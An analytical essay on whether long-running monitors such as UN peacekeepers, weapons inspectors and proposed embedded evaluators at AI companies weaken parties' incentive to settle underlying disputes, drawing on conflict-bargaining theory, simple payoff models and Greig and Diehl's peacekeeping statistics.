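# Do Standing Monitors Reduce the Pressure to Settle the Disputes They Oversee?

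## What a monitor does and what it leaves unsettled

A monitor is a person or body that observes and reports whether parties keep to agreed terms. United Nations observers watch ceasefire lines, inspectors visit nuclear plants, and in some American cities a court appoints a monitor to track police reform. None of them decides the underlying dispute. If a monitor does the job well and never leaves, the parties may find life under observation bearable enough to put off hard compromises. In *Peacekeeping*, the political scientists Greig and Diehl describe this as a common criticism of long United Nations missions and warn that such a mission may become impossible to withdraw.

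The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued that AI companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. He also proposed that each leading company admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Limits on the rate of progress would come from a separate effort, in which companies in democratic countries coordinate with help from their governments, and those governments also seek coordination with authoritarian ones. By November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, but speed limits and pacing rules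 were still items in an outline for legislation.

Amodei expects the monitors to help the parties agree. He wrote that voluntary standard-setting "will go better with the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). But companies can also cite evaluators to argue that no slowdown is necessary. When the nonprofit METR received employee-level access to Anthropic in October, CNA reported that AI companies were pitching outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

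Evaluators can establish that a company kept its promises, but somebody else has to decide whether the promises were strict enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who should set the pace and whether the industry should police itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks a narrower question about the risk reports that Amodei wants independent auditors to check: who decides what must be in them, and whether they are good enough? He thinks embedded evaluators may be part of the answer.

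The dispute between the United States and China is older and wider. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when officials from the two countries met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also plan a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a notification mechanism was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. Each government would report on itself, so the channel is not yet a monitor, though the think tank IFP recommends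 that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

If these efforts succeed, outsiders will monitor AI companies, and perhaps rival states, for the foreseeable future. Would anyone then still need to settle how fast companies should build AI, under what limits, and who decides?

### A freeze under inspection

An invented case helps distinguish the terms. Two neighbouring countries, Upland and Lowland, draw water from an aquifer beneath their border, and each claims the larger share. Lowland starts drilling, and Upland threatens to destroy the rigs. They then agree to freeze drilling and let a team of foreign hydrologists inspect the existing wells.

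The hydrologists are the monitor. Their *mandate*, the legal authority that sets what a monitor may do and for how long, lasts twelve months. It allows them to enter any wellfield at a day's notice, read the meters and publish the readings, but not to decide how the water is divided.

*Verification* means the methods monitors use to establish whether a party is complying, such as sealed meters, satellite photographs of drilling rigs and surprise visits. Peace practitioners often use the word more narrowly. Inclusive Peace's *Civil Society's Role in Monitoring and Verifying Peace Agreements* (2021) treats monitoring as collecting information and verification as the judgement about compliance based on it. PILPG's *Ceasefire Verification and Monitoring* reserves verification for the technical assessment of specific terms, such as the redeployment of heavy weapons, usually by a small team of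 military experts. Either way, for a hydrologist, reading a meter is a different task from declaring a breach. Lowland can still argue at length about what a reading proves, even though it can hardly dispute the reading itself.

Verification gives a party a reason to hold back. According to UNIDIR's handbook on arms control, *Coming to Terms with Security*, good verification arrangements reassure a state that giving up a weapon will improve its security and not damage it. Upland leaves its rigs idle because it would soon learn if Lowland's were running. Verification eases what political scientists call a *commitment problem*, the difficulty of settling when one party cannot trust another to keep its promise later.

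Suppose a Lowland well collapses and engineers bore a replacement ten metres away. Whether the replacement counts as a new well is a dispute about compliance, which the hydrologists can settle, or the two governments can settle by adding a clause to the freeze. The *underlying dispute*, the disagreement that made monitoring necessary, is over how much water each country has a right to, and meter readings can't resolve it. The parties can also quarrel over the monitoring itself, for instance over whether the hydrologists may publish figures that Upland regards as secret. AI companies and their evaluators had such a quarrel in October 2026. The Indian Express, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not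 accurately describe all of its discussions. Negotiators could resolve every point about publication without addressing the pace of AI development.

A *settlement* is an agreement that decides the underlying dispute, in whole or in part. A treaty that gave Upland 60 per cent of the water would be a settlement, and one that divided only the northern wellfields would be a partial settlement. Neither the freeze nor a ceasefire is a settlement. The United Nations' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* treats a ceasefire as a chance to lay the foundation for comprehensive peace talks. Until the talks succeed, the parties live with the *status quo*, here the rates of pumping on the day the freeze began. The status quo usually favours one side. Here it favours Lowland, which had drilled more wells by that day and keeps the extra water for every year in which the talks fail.

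### How long the parties expect the monitor to stay

A *standing monitor* has no end date, or has a mandate that is routinely renewed. A *temporary monitor* has a mandate that ends at a date or event that the parties expect to be enforced. The difference depends on what the parties expect, and the legal text can be a poor guide to that. If Upland and Lowland have extended the hydrologists' twelve-month mandate twenty times without debate, both finance ministries will have budgeted for another extension. The United Nations force in Cyprus is in effect a standing monitor. It has been there since 1964, and its mandate in 2021 was for six months, according to Global Observatory's *Cyprus*. Conversely, a monitor with no end date on paper may be temporary if the country that pays for it has announced that it will stop paying and everybody believes the announcement.

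The length of a term is a weak guide to how long the parties expect a monitor to stay. Suppose that a mandate runs for six months and that the parties see the same chance of renewal, *p*, at every expiry. They should then expect the monitor to serve 1/(1 − *p*) terms on average. If they put the chance at 50 per cent, that is two terms, or one year. If they put it at 95 per cent, it is twenty terms, or ten years, under the same legal text. The two sides may also have different expectations. If Upland believes the mandate will lapse in the spring while Lowland counts on another renewal, only Upland is negotiating against a deadline.

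Some agreements end monitoring through a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a duty or a monitoring power on a stated date. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish an entire class of nuclear weapons and accepted intrusive inspections on each other's soil. *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015) records that the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, though satellite surveillance continued.

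Embedded evaluators are harder to classify. Amodei describes them as "ongoing" and "permanent", which would fit a standing monitor, but Anthropic's commitment is voluntary. Until a law requires the access, it will last only as long as the company is willing to grant it.

### Before a settlement and after one

Apart from their end date, the INF inspectors differed from the hydrologists in when they arrived. The inspectors came after the two governments had decided what would happen to the missiles, and they checked that it happened. The hydrologists came while the water was still in dispute. A monitor can weaken the pressure to settle only if the dispute is still open, because after a full settlement nothing is left to settle.

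Greig and Diehl emphasize this difference in timing. They write that the most successful peacekeeping operations deploy after a peace agreement, and they suggest that the *prospect* of peacekeepers may help the parties to sign. Upland might accept a smaller share of the water if it knew that inspectors would guard that share afterwards. However, parties that have signed a peace agreement have already shown that they want peace, or at least prefer it to the alternatives. Peacekeepers who arrive at that point therefore have an easier task, and their better results do not by themselves prove that earlier peacekeepers did harm.

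Partial settlements blur the line between monitoring a settlement and monitoring an open dispute. If a treaty divides the northern wellfields but only freezes drilling in the south, the same hydrologists do both. AI is a clearer case for now. Evaluators check commitments that a company has made for itself, but companies and governments have not yet agreed on limits to the pace of development. The monitoring has therefore started before a settlement, and at least one company's chief executive describes the monitors as permanent. The worry about standing monitors applies most directly to this combination.

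### Three versions of the claim

People who say that monitors freeze conflicts may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is that long-serving monitors and unsettled disputes tend to occur together. A count can test this if it covers every monitor who ever served. Suppose ten missions begin in the same year, and seven go home within five years because their disputes settle. Twenty years later, a list of current missions would include only the three whose disputes are deadlocked, and a reader could conclude that monitors never lead to settlement. Even a sound count would not show which causes which, since an unsettled dispute is itself a reason for a monitor to stay. Global Observatory makes a similar point about the Cyprus force, arguing that peacekeeping can be effective even when peacemaking fails, and that a long deployment does not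 prove a mission ineffective.

A stronger version of the claim is that monitoring *lengthens* stalemate, so that settlement comes later than it would have without the monitor, or never comes. To test this, researchers have to compare monitored disputes with similar unmonitored ones, which is difficult because governments do not assign monitors at random. If they send monitors to the most stubborn disputes, monitored disputes will last longer even if the monitors have no influence on the parties. Monitored disputes will instead settle sooner if governments choose those in which both sides are already tired of fighting, and this will hide any harm the monitors do. This is a *selection effect*, a misleading correlation that arises because the disputes that receive monitors already differ from the rest. Researchers can address it by measuring how stubborn each dispute was before the monitor came,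 or by looking for monitors who arrived or left for reasons unrelated to the dispute, such as a budget cut.

Single cases can also help if they show whether offers stopped when the hydrologists arrived, whether offers resumed as the mandate ran down, or whether a minister told colleagues that there was no hurry. A fall in the number of meetings is weaker evidence than a delay in settlement, because ten idle meetings may achieve less than one serious one. To learn whether temporary monitors do better, a researcher would also need to know which end dates the parties took seriously, and the text of a mandate does not show that. Conciliation Resources' *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) warns that ceasefires and the ways of monitoring them vary so much that it is hard to reach general findings about what works.

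The strongest version of the claim holds that the parties would be better off without the monitor. Showing that monitoring causes delay does not prove this, because a long, quiet deadlock may do less harm than a short, violent one. Suppose that without inspectors, Upland and Lowland would fight for three years, suffer ten units of harm a year, and then settle. With inspectors, they stay deadlocked for twenty-five years, suffer one unit a year, and then settle on the same terms. Monitoring has prolonged the dispute by twenty-two years but spared the parties five units of harm. It would leave them worse off only if the deadlock lasted more than thirty years. This calculation is crude, because delay can change the available terms and a war can end in something worse than a compromise. Still, anyone who makes the strongest claim must estimate how much harm the parties would have suffered without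 the monitor, which nobody observed.

Practitioners tend to think that ceasefires would fare badly without monitors. Potter (2004), in *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*, writes that ceasefires can rarely be expected to hold without effective monitoring and verification. Her paper draws on the experience of mediators, so this is an informed judgement, not a measurement. Greig and Diehl's caution is more telling because they believe that peacekeepers do reduce the chances of diplomacy. They consider holding peacekeepers back until the belligerents reach a *hurting stalemate*, a deadlock that neither side can win and that hurts both more than they are willing to bear. They warn that governments that waited would have to stand by during a humanitarian crisis. The war might also draw in neighbouring states, as it did in the Congo, and the agreement might never come.

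With AI, too, the likely alternative to a monitored deadlock may be an unmonitored race. President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", as the newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Removing the evaluators would change neither government's position, and outsiders would know less about what the companies do. But the aquifer calculation includes only the parties' own losses. Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could soon take over much of the internet, and most of the people this would hurt have no part in negotiations over the pace of AI development. A deadlock that suits the companies and the two governments could still be bad for everyone else.

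## How monitoring can weaken or strengthen the wish to settle

Most of the theory on this question concerns peacekeepers, soldiers whom the United Nations usually stations between armies after a ceasefire. Like other monitors, they watch the ceasefire line, but they also stand in the way of a new attack. In *The Peacekeeping-Peacemaking Dilemma*, Greig and Diehl (2005) distinguish optimistic arguments, in which calm gives diplomacy a chance, from pessimistic ones, in which calm removes the reasons to compromise. Their own data supported the pessimists, more clearly in conflicts between states than in civil wars. Both sides agree that a successful peacekeeping force makes the deadlock easier to live with, but they disagree about whether this makes the parties more or less likely to settle.

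### A cheaper deadlock with no deadline

The political scientist Zartman (2000) argues in *Ripeness* that timing matters more than finding the right proposal, which is where mediators often put their effort. When parties can no longer win alone and the deadlock has become painful, they turn to proposals that have usually been available for years. He calls a conflict *ripe* when both sides perceive a hurting stalemate and a way out, meaning a sense that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one. Serious talks can't begin without ripeness, but it doesn't guarantee them, because somebody still has to act on the opportunity.

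Greig and Diehl reason that when peacekeepers stop the deaths and the drain on the treasury, each side can harden its position and turn mediators away. By this logic, early deployment does the most harm because it comes before the war's losses have built up. Late deployment could also do harm. Zartman (2007), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, holds that the pressure of the stalemate has to continue once negotiations have started, so a monitor who brings relief halfway through the talks may slow them down.

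How much a monitor eases the pressure to settle depends on what is causing that pressure. Zartman argues that a stalemate exists only if the parties perceive it, however clear the evidence looks to outsiders. He cites the South African negotiations of 1990 to 1994, which the two sides opened because they feared a coming catastrophe, not because of the casualties they were already suffering. Observers who prevented street violence would not have removed that fear.

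Greig and Diehl complain that researchers often infer ripeness from the outcome, concluding that a situation was not ripe because the parties did not settle. Zartman answers that researchers can look for ripeness independently, in leaders' statements about pain and impasse and in figures on casualties and costs. By that standard, a failed round of talks under a monitor is weak evidence that the monitor caused the delay. Better evidence would be that leaders had described the deadlock as unbearable before the monitor came and stopped doing so afterwards.

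An approaching catastrophe also works as a deadline, because the parties expect matters to get much worse if they do nothing. Zartman compares the stalemate to an endless plateau and the catastrophe to a precipice. A monitor can remove the threat of catastrophe while leaving the stalemate in place. According to Greig and Diehl, studies of mediation consistently find that deadlines make settlement more likely, but peacekeeping operations have no deadline in practice. Parties that count on renewal do not fear that fighting will resume when a mandate expires, so they can hold out for better terms.

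### What the fighting would have shown

A different argument for pessimism starts from the question of why countries go to war when a peaceful division could leave both better off. Suppose Upland and Lowland, the invented neighbours who share an aquifer, each value the disputed water at 100 units. A war would do each country damage equal to 10 units, and Upland would have a 60 per cent chance of winning the water. Fighting is then worth 60 minus 10, or 50 units, to Upland and 40 minus 10, or 30 units, to Lowland. Any division that gives Upland between 50 and 70 units leaves both countries better off than a war would.

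*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main explanations for why states go to war even when their leaders calculate sensibly. First, each side has private information about its strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, because a government that appears stronger than it is may get a better deal. Second, the states face a commitment problem, because at least one side would have an incentive to break the bargain later. Fearon finds a third explanation, that the object of the dispute cannot be divided, less convincing because states can usually compensate each other in some other way.

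Private information can eliminate the range of bargains that both sides would accept. If Upland puts its chance of victory at 80 per cent and Lowland puts its own at 60 per cent, Upland will insist on at least 70 units and Lowland on at least 50. Their demands total 120, but there are only 100 units to share. After a year of war, Upland might lower its estimate to 65 per cent and Lowland to 45. They would then demand 55 and 35, which leaves 10 units to spare. The two governments still disagree about their chances of winning, but the disagreement is now smaller than the joint cost of fighting on.

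*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) explains how wars end, using the approach Fearon used to explain how they start. In its model, two states take turns making offers and fight a battle after each refusal. One state does not know the true odds of winning a battle and learns about them from the results. The war can end once the two sides' expectations are close enough, even if neither believes it will lose.

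The pessimists' second argument is that if the parties learn from fighting what a settlement should look like, peacekeepers interrupt that learning. Greig and Diehl doubt that a ceasefire shows the parties have already learned enough, because armies also stop fighting to rearm, to protect a government's reputation or to satisfy opinion at home, and parties that had learned enough could simply settle. They expect peacekeepers to do less damage to mediation than to direct negotiation, because a mediator may be able to supply some of the missing information, and accepting an outsider's invitation looks less like weakness than asking the enemy to talk.

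Slantchev's model also suggests that the pessimists overestimate how much states learn from battle. The side that lacks information learns more from the offers its opponent makes and refuses than from the battlefield, where results are noisy. He notes that readiness to talk can reveal so much that states may have good reason to put off explicit diplomacy until after an armistice. If so, learning could speed up during a ceasefire. But the offers in his model are informative partly because a refusal brings another battle, which a weak state is less able to withstand. Under a well-kept ceasefire, weak and strong states can refuse with equally little risk, so the other side should learn less from a refusal.

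### Who gains from delay

Local people also come to depend on a long mission for income. In *Why Peacekeeping Does Not Promote Peace*, Jett, a retired American ambassador, notes that the United Nations spends a significant part of its multibillion-dollar peacekeeping budget where the missions operate and hires many local people. Closing a mission ends their jobs and takes customers away from local businesses. Jett would make the host countries pay for the missions instead. But a driver or a landlord has little say in whether two presidents sign a treaty, so the incentive to keep a mission probably matters most where the negotiators also benefit from the spending.

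Monitors have careers and budgets of their own, which could give them an interest in the dispute staying open. In *Give War a Chance*, the strategist Luttwak (1999) makes a similar argument about charities that help war refugees. He says they want to perpetuate themselves, like any other institution, and therefore seek out conflicts that attract cameras and donations. Monitors' interest in an open dispute would weaken or even reverse if the settlement itself needed monitoring, because signing would then give them more work.

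Monitoring can also take attention away from the underlying dispute. Every alleged breach calls for a meeting, a reply and perhaps a new rule, and diplomats can make progress on these without settling the main question. Jett gives an extreme example from the aftermath of the 1998–2000 border war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire and asked an arbitration commission to draw the border, while peacekeepers watched the zone between the armies. Ethiopia began to obstruct the work when it concluded that the process was going against it. Eritrea then cut off the peacekeepers' fuel to draw the world's attention to the delay. The United Nations now had to deal with a dispute over fuel as well as the one over the border, and it eventually withdrew the force.

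Jett believes that the withdrawal helped to end the conflict because both countries again had to bear the burden of it. After further rounds of fighting, Ethiopia accepted the loss of territory. The sequence fits the argument that parties feel less pressure to settle when a deadlock is easy to sustain, but it does not show how long Ethiopia would have held out if the peacekeepers had stayed. The case was also unusual because arbitrators already had the job of deciding the border, so the parties did not have to devise a compromise.

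A deadlock often suits one side better than the other. Zartman argues that settlement requires a stalemate that hurts both parties, but a monitor can easily leave one of them comfortable. Lowland, which pumps more water under the freeze, has no reason to hurry toward a settlement. Jett describes governments that move their own citizens into disputed territory while peacekeepers observe the ceasefire, which makes the land harder to give back each year. Luttwak argues that an imposed armistice protects the weaker side from the consequences of refusing concessions, so it can keep refusing.

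Even a leader whose country would gain from peace may prefer to wait. Settling a border means giving up some claimed land, which rivals at home will call a betrayal. Jett writes that the leader loses nothing by leaving the border unsettled, and peacekeepers make that choice even easier.

### Calm, cover and a guarantee

The optimists argue first that fighting damages diplomacy. As a war goes on, Greig and Diehl explain, each side becomes psychologically committed to it and wants to punish the enemy and recover something for what it has already lost. Some people also profit from the war. A lasting ceasefire interrupts this process and gives the parties time to build a little trust. It also frees leaders' attention. During heavy fighting, they think about the next offensive, or at best the next truce, and put off questions such as where the border should run. Monitoring that works quietly therefore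 gives leaders time to address the dispute, whereas the diversion of attention described above happens when the parties contest the monitoring.

Calm also makes it politically safer for leaders to negotiate. A president who opens talks while soldiers are dying risks looking like an appeaser, and the enemy may treat the first concession as a sign of weakness and demand more. Both risks shrink when the fighting stops. Jett and the optimists describe the same relief but imagine different leaders. A leader who wants to settle but fears the voters can use the calm to negotiate, while one who never wanted to settle can use it to do nothing. Predicting a monitor's effect therefore requires knowing why the leader was refusing to settle.

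Outsiders also react to monitors. Peacekeepers can pass on information about the conflict and the prospects for resolving it, which may encourage mediators to step in. Their presence may also persuade the parties that foreign governments will spend money on a settlement. But Greig and Diehl also suggest that once a conflict has gone quiet, foreign governments may see no urgency and offer less mediation. The optimistic arguments all assume that the ceasefire holds.

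The most important thing a monitor can do is ease a commitment problem. In the aquifer dispute, it would do this by detecting any secret drilling after a settlement. Greig and Diehl suggest that, with such a guarantee, parties may agree to more detailed terms and cover more of the issues between them. They may also feel less need to strike first in a crisis. Upland must also be able to act on a reported breach before the loss becomes permanent.

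### Luttwak's case for letting wars run

Luttwak draws the most radical conclusion from the pessimistic arguments, which is that outsiders should "let minor wars burn themselves out." He writes that war can resolve political conflicts, but only if it continues until one side wins decisively or all sides are exhausted, and that outsiders keep stopping it early. He claims that the Arab–Israeli war of 1948–49 might have ended within weeks if two ceasefires ordered by the Security Council had not let the armies recover. In the Balkans, each pause gave the combatants time to recruit and train for the next round. He argues that the Dayton accords, which stopped the war in Bosnia, left three armed camps there, none of which was threatened with defeat or had enough reason to negotiate a lasting peace.

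He objects to armistices only when no negotiated peace accord follows. He also accepts that during the Cold War it was better to freeze small conflicts than to risk a nuclear exchange between the superpowers, even though this led to more war among lesser powers. His advice therefore depends on the fighting staying contained.

The humanitarian reply is that the people who decide when a war ends are seldom those who suffer most from it. Civilians can starve for years without putting any pressure on a militia that does not depend on them. Some fighters do not tire because they profit from the war, so exhaustion may never end it. Jett, a critic of peacekeeping, describes current conflicts in which militias, insurgents and even officials prolong the violence to bargain over resources. Greig and Diehl recall that leading members of the United Nations resisted sending peacekeepers to the Congo in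 1999 until the warring parties had a peace agreement. Many civilians died in the meantime, and the eventual comprehensive agreement did not last long.

The other ending Luttwak has in mind is victory by the stronger side, which can mean massacre. He writes that the United Nations would do more for peace if it helped the strong defeat the weak faster. At Srebrenica in 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 7,000 Muslim men and boys whom Dutch peacekeepers had failed to protect. Luttwak uses the massacre as evidence against peacekeeping, and those peacekeepers did fail terribly. But the massacre is at least as good an argument for protecting people properly, and a faster Serb victory would hardly have saved the victims.

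The part of Luttwak's argument that applies to monitors is that an armistice can shield a party from the consequences of refusing to compromise. That claim is narrower than his conclusion. Whether those consequences are worth restoring depends on how severe they are and who suffers them.

### An illustrative model

A small invented model shows how these effects fit together. A party to a monitored dispute has a settlement on the table and can sign it now or wait one more period. Waiting costs *c*, which includes casualties, military spending and lost trade. With probability *p*, better terms will appear during that period, worth an extra *G*. The model assumes that today's terms stay open and that the party values a future gain as highly as a present one (economists would say that it does not discount the future). The party then settles now if waiting costs more than it can be expected to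 gain:

*c* > *pG*

If *p* is 0.1 and *G* is 20, the expected gain from waiting is 2. A party that loses 5 from a period of deadlock will therefore sign. If a monitor reduces that loss to 1, the party will prefer to wait, even though the terms are the same and it likes them as much as before.

Next, suppose the monitor leaves at the start of the period with probability *q*. By waiting, the party loses 1 if the monitor stays and 5, as before, if the monitor leaves. The expected loss is (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 5 = 1 + 4*q*. When *q* is greater than 0.25, this loss exceeds 2 and the party settles again.

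| Situation | Expected cost of waiting | Expected gain from waiting | What the party does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 5 | 2 | Settles |
| Monitor certain to stay | 1 | 2 | Waits |
| 10 per cent chance that the monitor leaves | 1.4 | 2 | Waits |
| 50 per cent chance that the monitor leaves | 3 | 2 | Settles |

The threat of the monitor's departure does not move every party to settle. A party that expects to gain 6 by waiting, perhaps because it thinks its rival's government is about to fall, will wait whether it loses 1 with the monitor present or 5 with the monitor gone. Sending the monitor home then makes the deadlock more painful without ending it. An end date can restore the pressure to settle only for a party that would have settled without a monitor. Because both parties must agree to a settlement, the threat has to be strong enough to move the one that expects to gain more by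 waiting. If Upland expects to gain 2 by waiting and Lowland expects to gain 4, a 30 per cent chance of departure will move Upland, but Lowland will hold out until the chance exceeds 75 per cent.

The assumption that today's terms stay open makes the case for waiting look too strong. If the terms are as likely to worsen by 20 as to improve by 20, the party gains nothing on average by waiting, and it will settle even when each period of delay lowers its payoff by only 1. Showing interest in an offer can also be dangerous. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) analyses a government that makes offers to rebels but cannot commit to keeping those offers unchanged. Rebels who accept reveal that they are weak, and the government may then offer less, so rebels may reasonably refuse terms they would like to have, however much the deadlock harms them.

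In the model so far, both sides keep the settlement. Suppose instead that a settlement is worth 10 more to a party than the deadlock if the other side honours it, but the other side will cheat with probability 0.4 and inflict a loss of 30. The expected loss is 12, so the settlement is worth 10 − 12 = −2 relative to the deadlock, and the party refuses. If monitoring after the settlement cuts the probability of cheating to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 3, so the settlement is worth 7 and the party accepts.

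This is why promising a monitor for after a settlement can encourage the parties to settle when having one already in place would discourage them. If outside governments offer inspectors only from the day the parties sign, a party still loses 5 in each period of deadlock, and the settlement has become safe. If they send the same inspectors now, the settlement may be just as safe, but the party loses only 1 a period while it waits for a better one. However, while the inspectors are held back, the parties and the people living among them continue to bear the loss of 5.

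### Where inspectors differ from peacekeepers

Peacekeepers interrupt the flow of information when they stop a war, but inspectors in a laboratory or a missile factory add to it. The private information Fearon describes concerns both capabilities and resolve, and inspectors can help reveal capabilities. A government can exaggerate its strength in a speech more easily than it can fake the reading on a sealed meter or a count of missiles. The argument that monitoring prevents parties from learning what they need to reach a bargain is therefore much weaker for inspection than for peacekeeping.

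Monitoring does not remove all uncertainty, because inspectors cannot measure resolve. The hydrologists can tell Upland how much water Lowland pumps, but not how much hardship the Lowlanders would endure to keep it. Better information about capabilities may make a party less willing to compromise, if it learns that it is stronger than it thought. Inspection can also make a deadlock easier to tolerate. Upland may feel secure for years if it knows exactly what Lowland is doing.

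The other difference is that peacekeepers usually guard a line that stays where it was on the day of the ceasefire, while inspectors may be watching something that grows. Suppose the agreement lets Lowland keep drilling as long as the hydrologists can count the wells. Lowland could comply perfectly and still improve its position every month. This is a *moving status quo*, in which the balance between the parties keeps changing while the dispute remains unsettled.

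Suppose that in the model, the terms available to Upland worsen by 2 each period and those available to Lowland improve by 2. The monitor keeps the direct loss from waiting at 1 for both. Upland therefore loses 3 by waiting for an expected gain of 2, so it wants to settle. Lowland loses 1 and can expect to gain 4, so it does not want to settle. Waiting still hurts Upland despite the monitor, and Upland may start to consider something worse than waiting.

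Fearon shows why preventive war can look rational to a declining state, even when both sides would prefer a bargain that they could enforce. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, and it would gladly promise to be moderate later. But the declining state knows that its rival will have an incentive to demand more once it is strong. Inspectors who only record the rising state's growth do not solve this commitment problem. They would have to verify a limit on that growth, which the parties would first have to agree on.

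*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to states racing towards artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It argues that private information and, above all, commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Embedded evaluators at AI companies would also face a moving status quo, because a company could truthfully report full compliance while its models became steadily more capable.

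Monitoring of this kind might still increase the pressure to settle. Zartman's precipice pushes parties to settle only if they see it, and inspectors who publish measurements of a growing capability could help them see it earlier. That could lead to talks if the parties also saw a way out, or to a pre-emptive attack if they did not.

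## What statistical studies of peacekeeping have found

Researchers have compared conflicts with United Nations peacekeepers to conflicts without them to find out whether monitors more often delay a settlement or bring one closer. The 2005 study by Greig and Diehl is the most useful here because it measured settlements, while most later research measures violence or talks.

### Counting talks and settlements

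For conflicts between states, Greig and Diehl studied *enduring rivalries*, which are pairs of states, such as India and Pakistan, that had at least six militarized disputes over twenty years or more. They counted each month of each rivalry from 1946 to 1996 as a separate observation, for a total of 18,020 rivalry-months. A parallel dataset covers 150 civil wars between 1946 and 1999, or 12,648 war-months. For each month, they recorded whether a United Nations mission was present, whether the parties negotiated directly or through a mediator, and the outcome of any talks.

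Talks counted as successful only if they settled at least some of the issues in dispute. A ceasefire did not count, because peacekeepers usually arrive after one, so a new ceasefire only restores what the parties had already agreed. In Bosnia, armies repeatedly broke ceasefires and agreed to new ones, and counting each one would have recorded many diplomatic successes while the war continued.

Talks are rare and do not happen at random. The rivalries had 275 months with mediation and 325 with negotiation. If governments meet only when a deal is already close, talks will look more effective than they are. Greig and Diehl therefore estimated two linked equations. One predicts whether talks take place in a given month from factors such as earlier wars, the severity of past disputes and the presence of peacekeepers. The other predicts whether those talks succeed, allowing for unmeasured factors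 that affected both whether the parties met and what resulted. Estimating both equations separates two ways peacekeepers could hold up a settlement, since the parties may never meet or may meet and fail to agree.

The researchers ran the analysis twice. One version ranked outcomes as failure, partial settlement or full settlement. The other, stricter version recorded only whether talks reached a threshold, which for rival states was a full settlement. For civil wars, partial settlements also counted, because negotiation had produced only 3 full agreements and mediation only 14.

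### Fewer talks between rival states

The table shows the estimated effect of peacekeepers in each version. A negative number means talks were less likely to happen, or to succeed, when peacekeepers were present. The standard error, in brackets, measures the uncertainty of each estimate. As a rule of thumb, an estimate less than twice the size of its standard error could easily be due to chance.

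| Conflict and kind of talks | Talks happen (graded version) | Talks happen (strict version) | Talks succeed (graded version) | Talks succeed (strict version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states, mediation | −0.53 (0.08) | −0.30 (0.10) | −0.34 (0.20) | −0.70 (0.42) |
| Rival states, negotiation | −0.30 (0.10) | −0.20 (0.11) | −0.11 (0.37) | −1.55 (0.67) |
| Civil wars, mediation | 0.12 (0.08) | 0.20 (0.09) | 0.22 (0.22) | 0.18 (0.19) |
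| Civil wars, negotiation | −0.29 (0.11) | −0.16 (0.17) | −0.05 (0.33) | 0.02 (0.21) |

Mediation took place in about 1.5 per cent of rivalry-months. For a rivalry with that chance of mediation, the two coefficients imply that peacekeepers reduce the chance to between 0.35 and 0.7 per cent, a fall of more than half. In the graded version, no other factor that Greig and Diehl measured was associated with as sharp a drop in talks.

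There is weaker evidence that talks are also less likely to succeed with peacekeepers present. The largest estimate, −1.55, is for full settlements that rival states negotiate without a mediator. If such talks had a 20 per cent chance of success without peacekeepers, the estimate implies a chance of less than 1 per cent with them. The estimate is uncertain enough that a fall to 14 per cent would also fit the data. For mediated talks, the estimates are negative in both versions but smaller in magnitude than twice their standard errors.

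In civil wars, the pattern largely disappears. Peacekeepers made no detectable difference to whether talks succeeded, and in the strict version mediation was more common when they were present. The graded estimate for direct negotiation is negative. Greig and Diehl call it statistically insignificant, but the figure they print is more than twice its standard error. In *Peacekeeping*, they say that the optimistic arguments are "wishful thinking more than reality." Their civil-war results give reason to doubt that peacekeepers help the parties settle, but they are not good evidence that peacekeepers do harm.

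Greig and Diehl found that when violence broke out despite the peacekeepers, mediators and the parties themselves made even fewer attempts to talk, in both rivalries and civil wars. This result fits neither side of the debate. If peacekeepers discourage talks by keeping the parties comfortable, talks should recover when a mission fails and fighting resumes. The researchers suggest that failure makes everyone less willing to try diplomacy, but they admit that the finding needs a better explanation. Selection might also explain it, if the missions that failed had gone to the conflicts least open to diplomacy.

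### How much ten rivalries can prove

The dataset has 18,020 rivalry-months, but peacekeepers served in only ten of the rivalries, and the months of one long mission are not independent tests of its effect. The ten rivalries also overlap, since the force in Cyprus counts towards both Turkey's rivalry with Greece and its rivalry with Cyprus. If a few of these disputes were hard to settle for reasons that nobody measured, that difficulty would look like an effect of peacekeeping. Greig and Diehl tried to enlarge the sample with several hundred less severe rivalries, but only two of those had peacekeepers.

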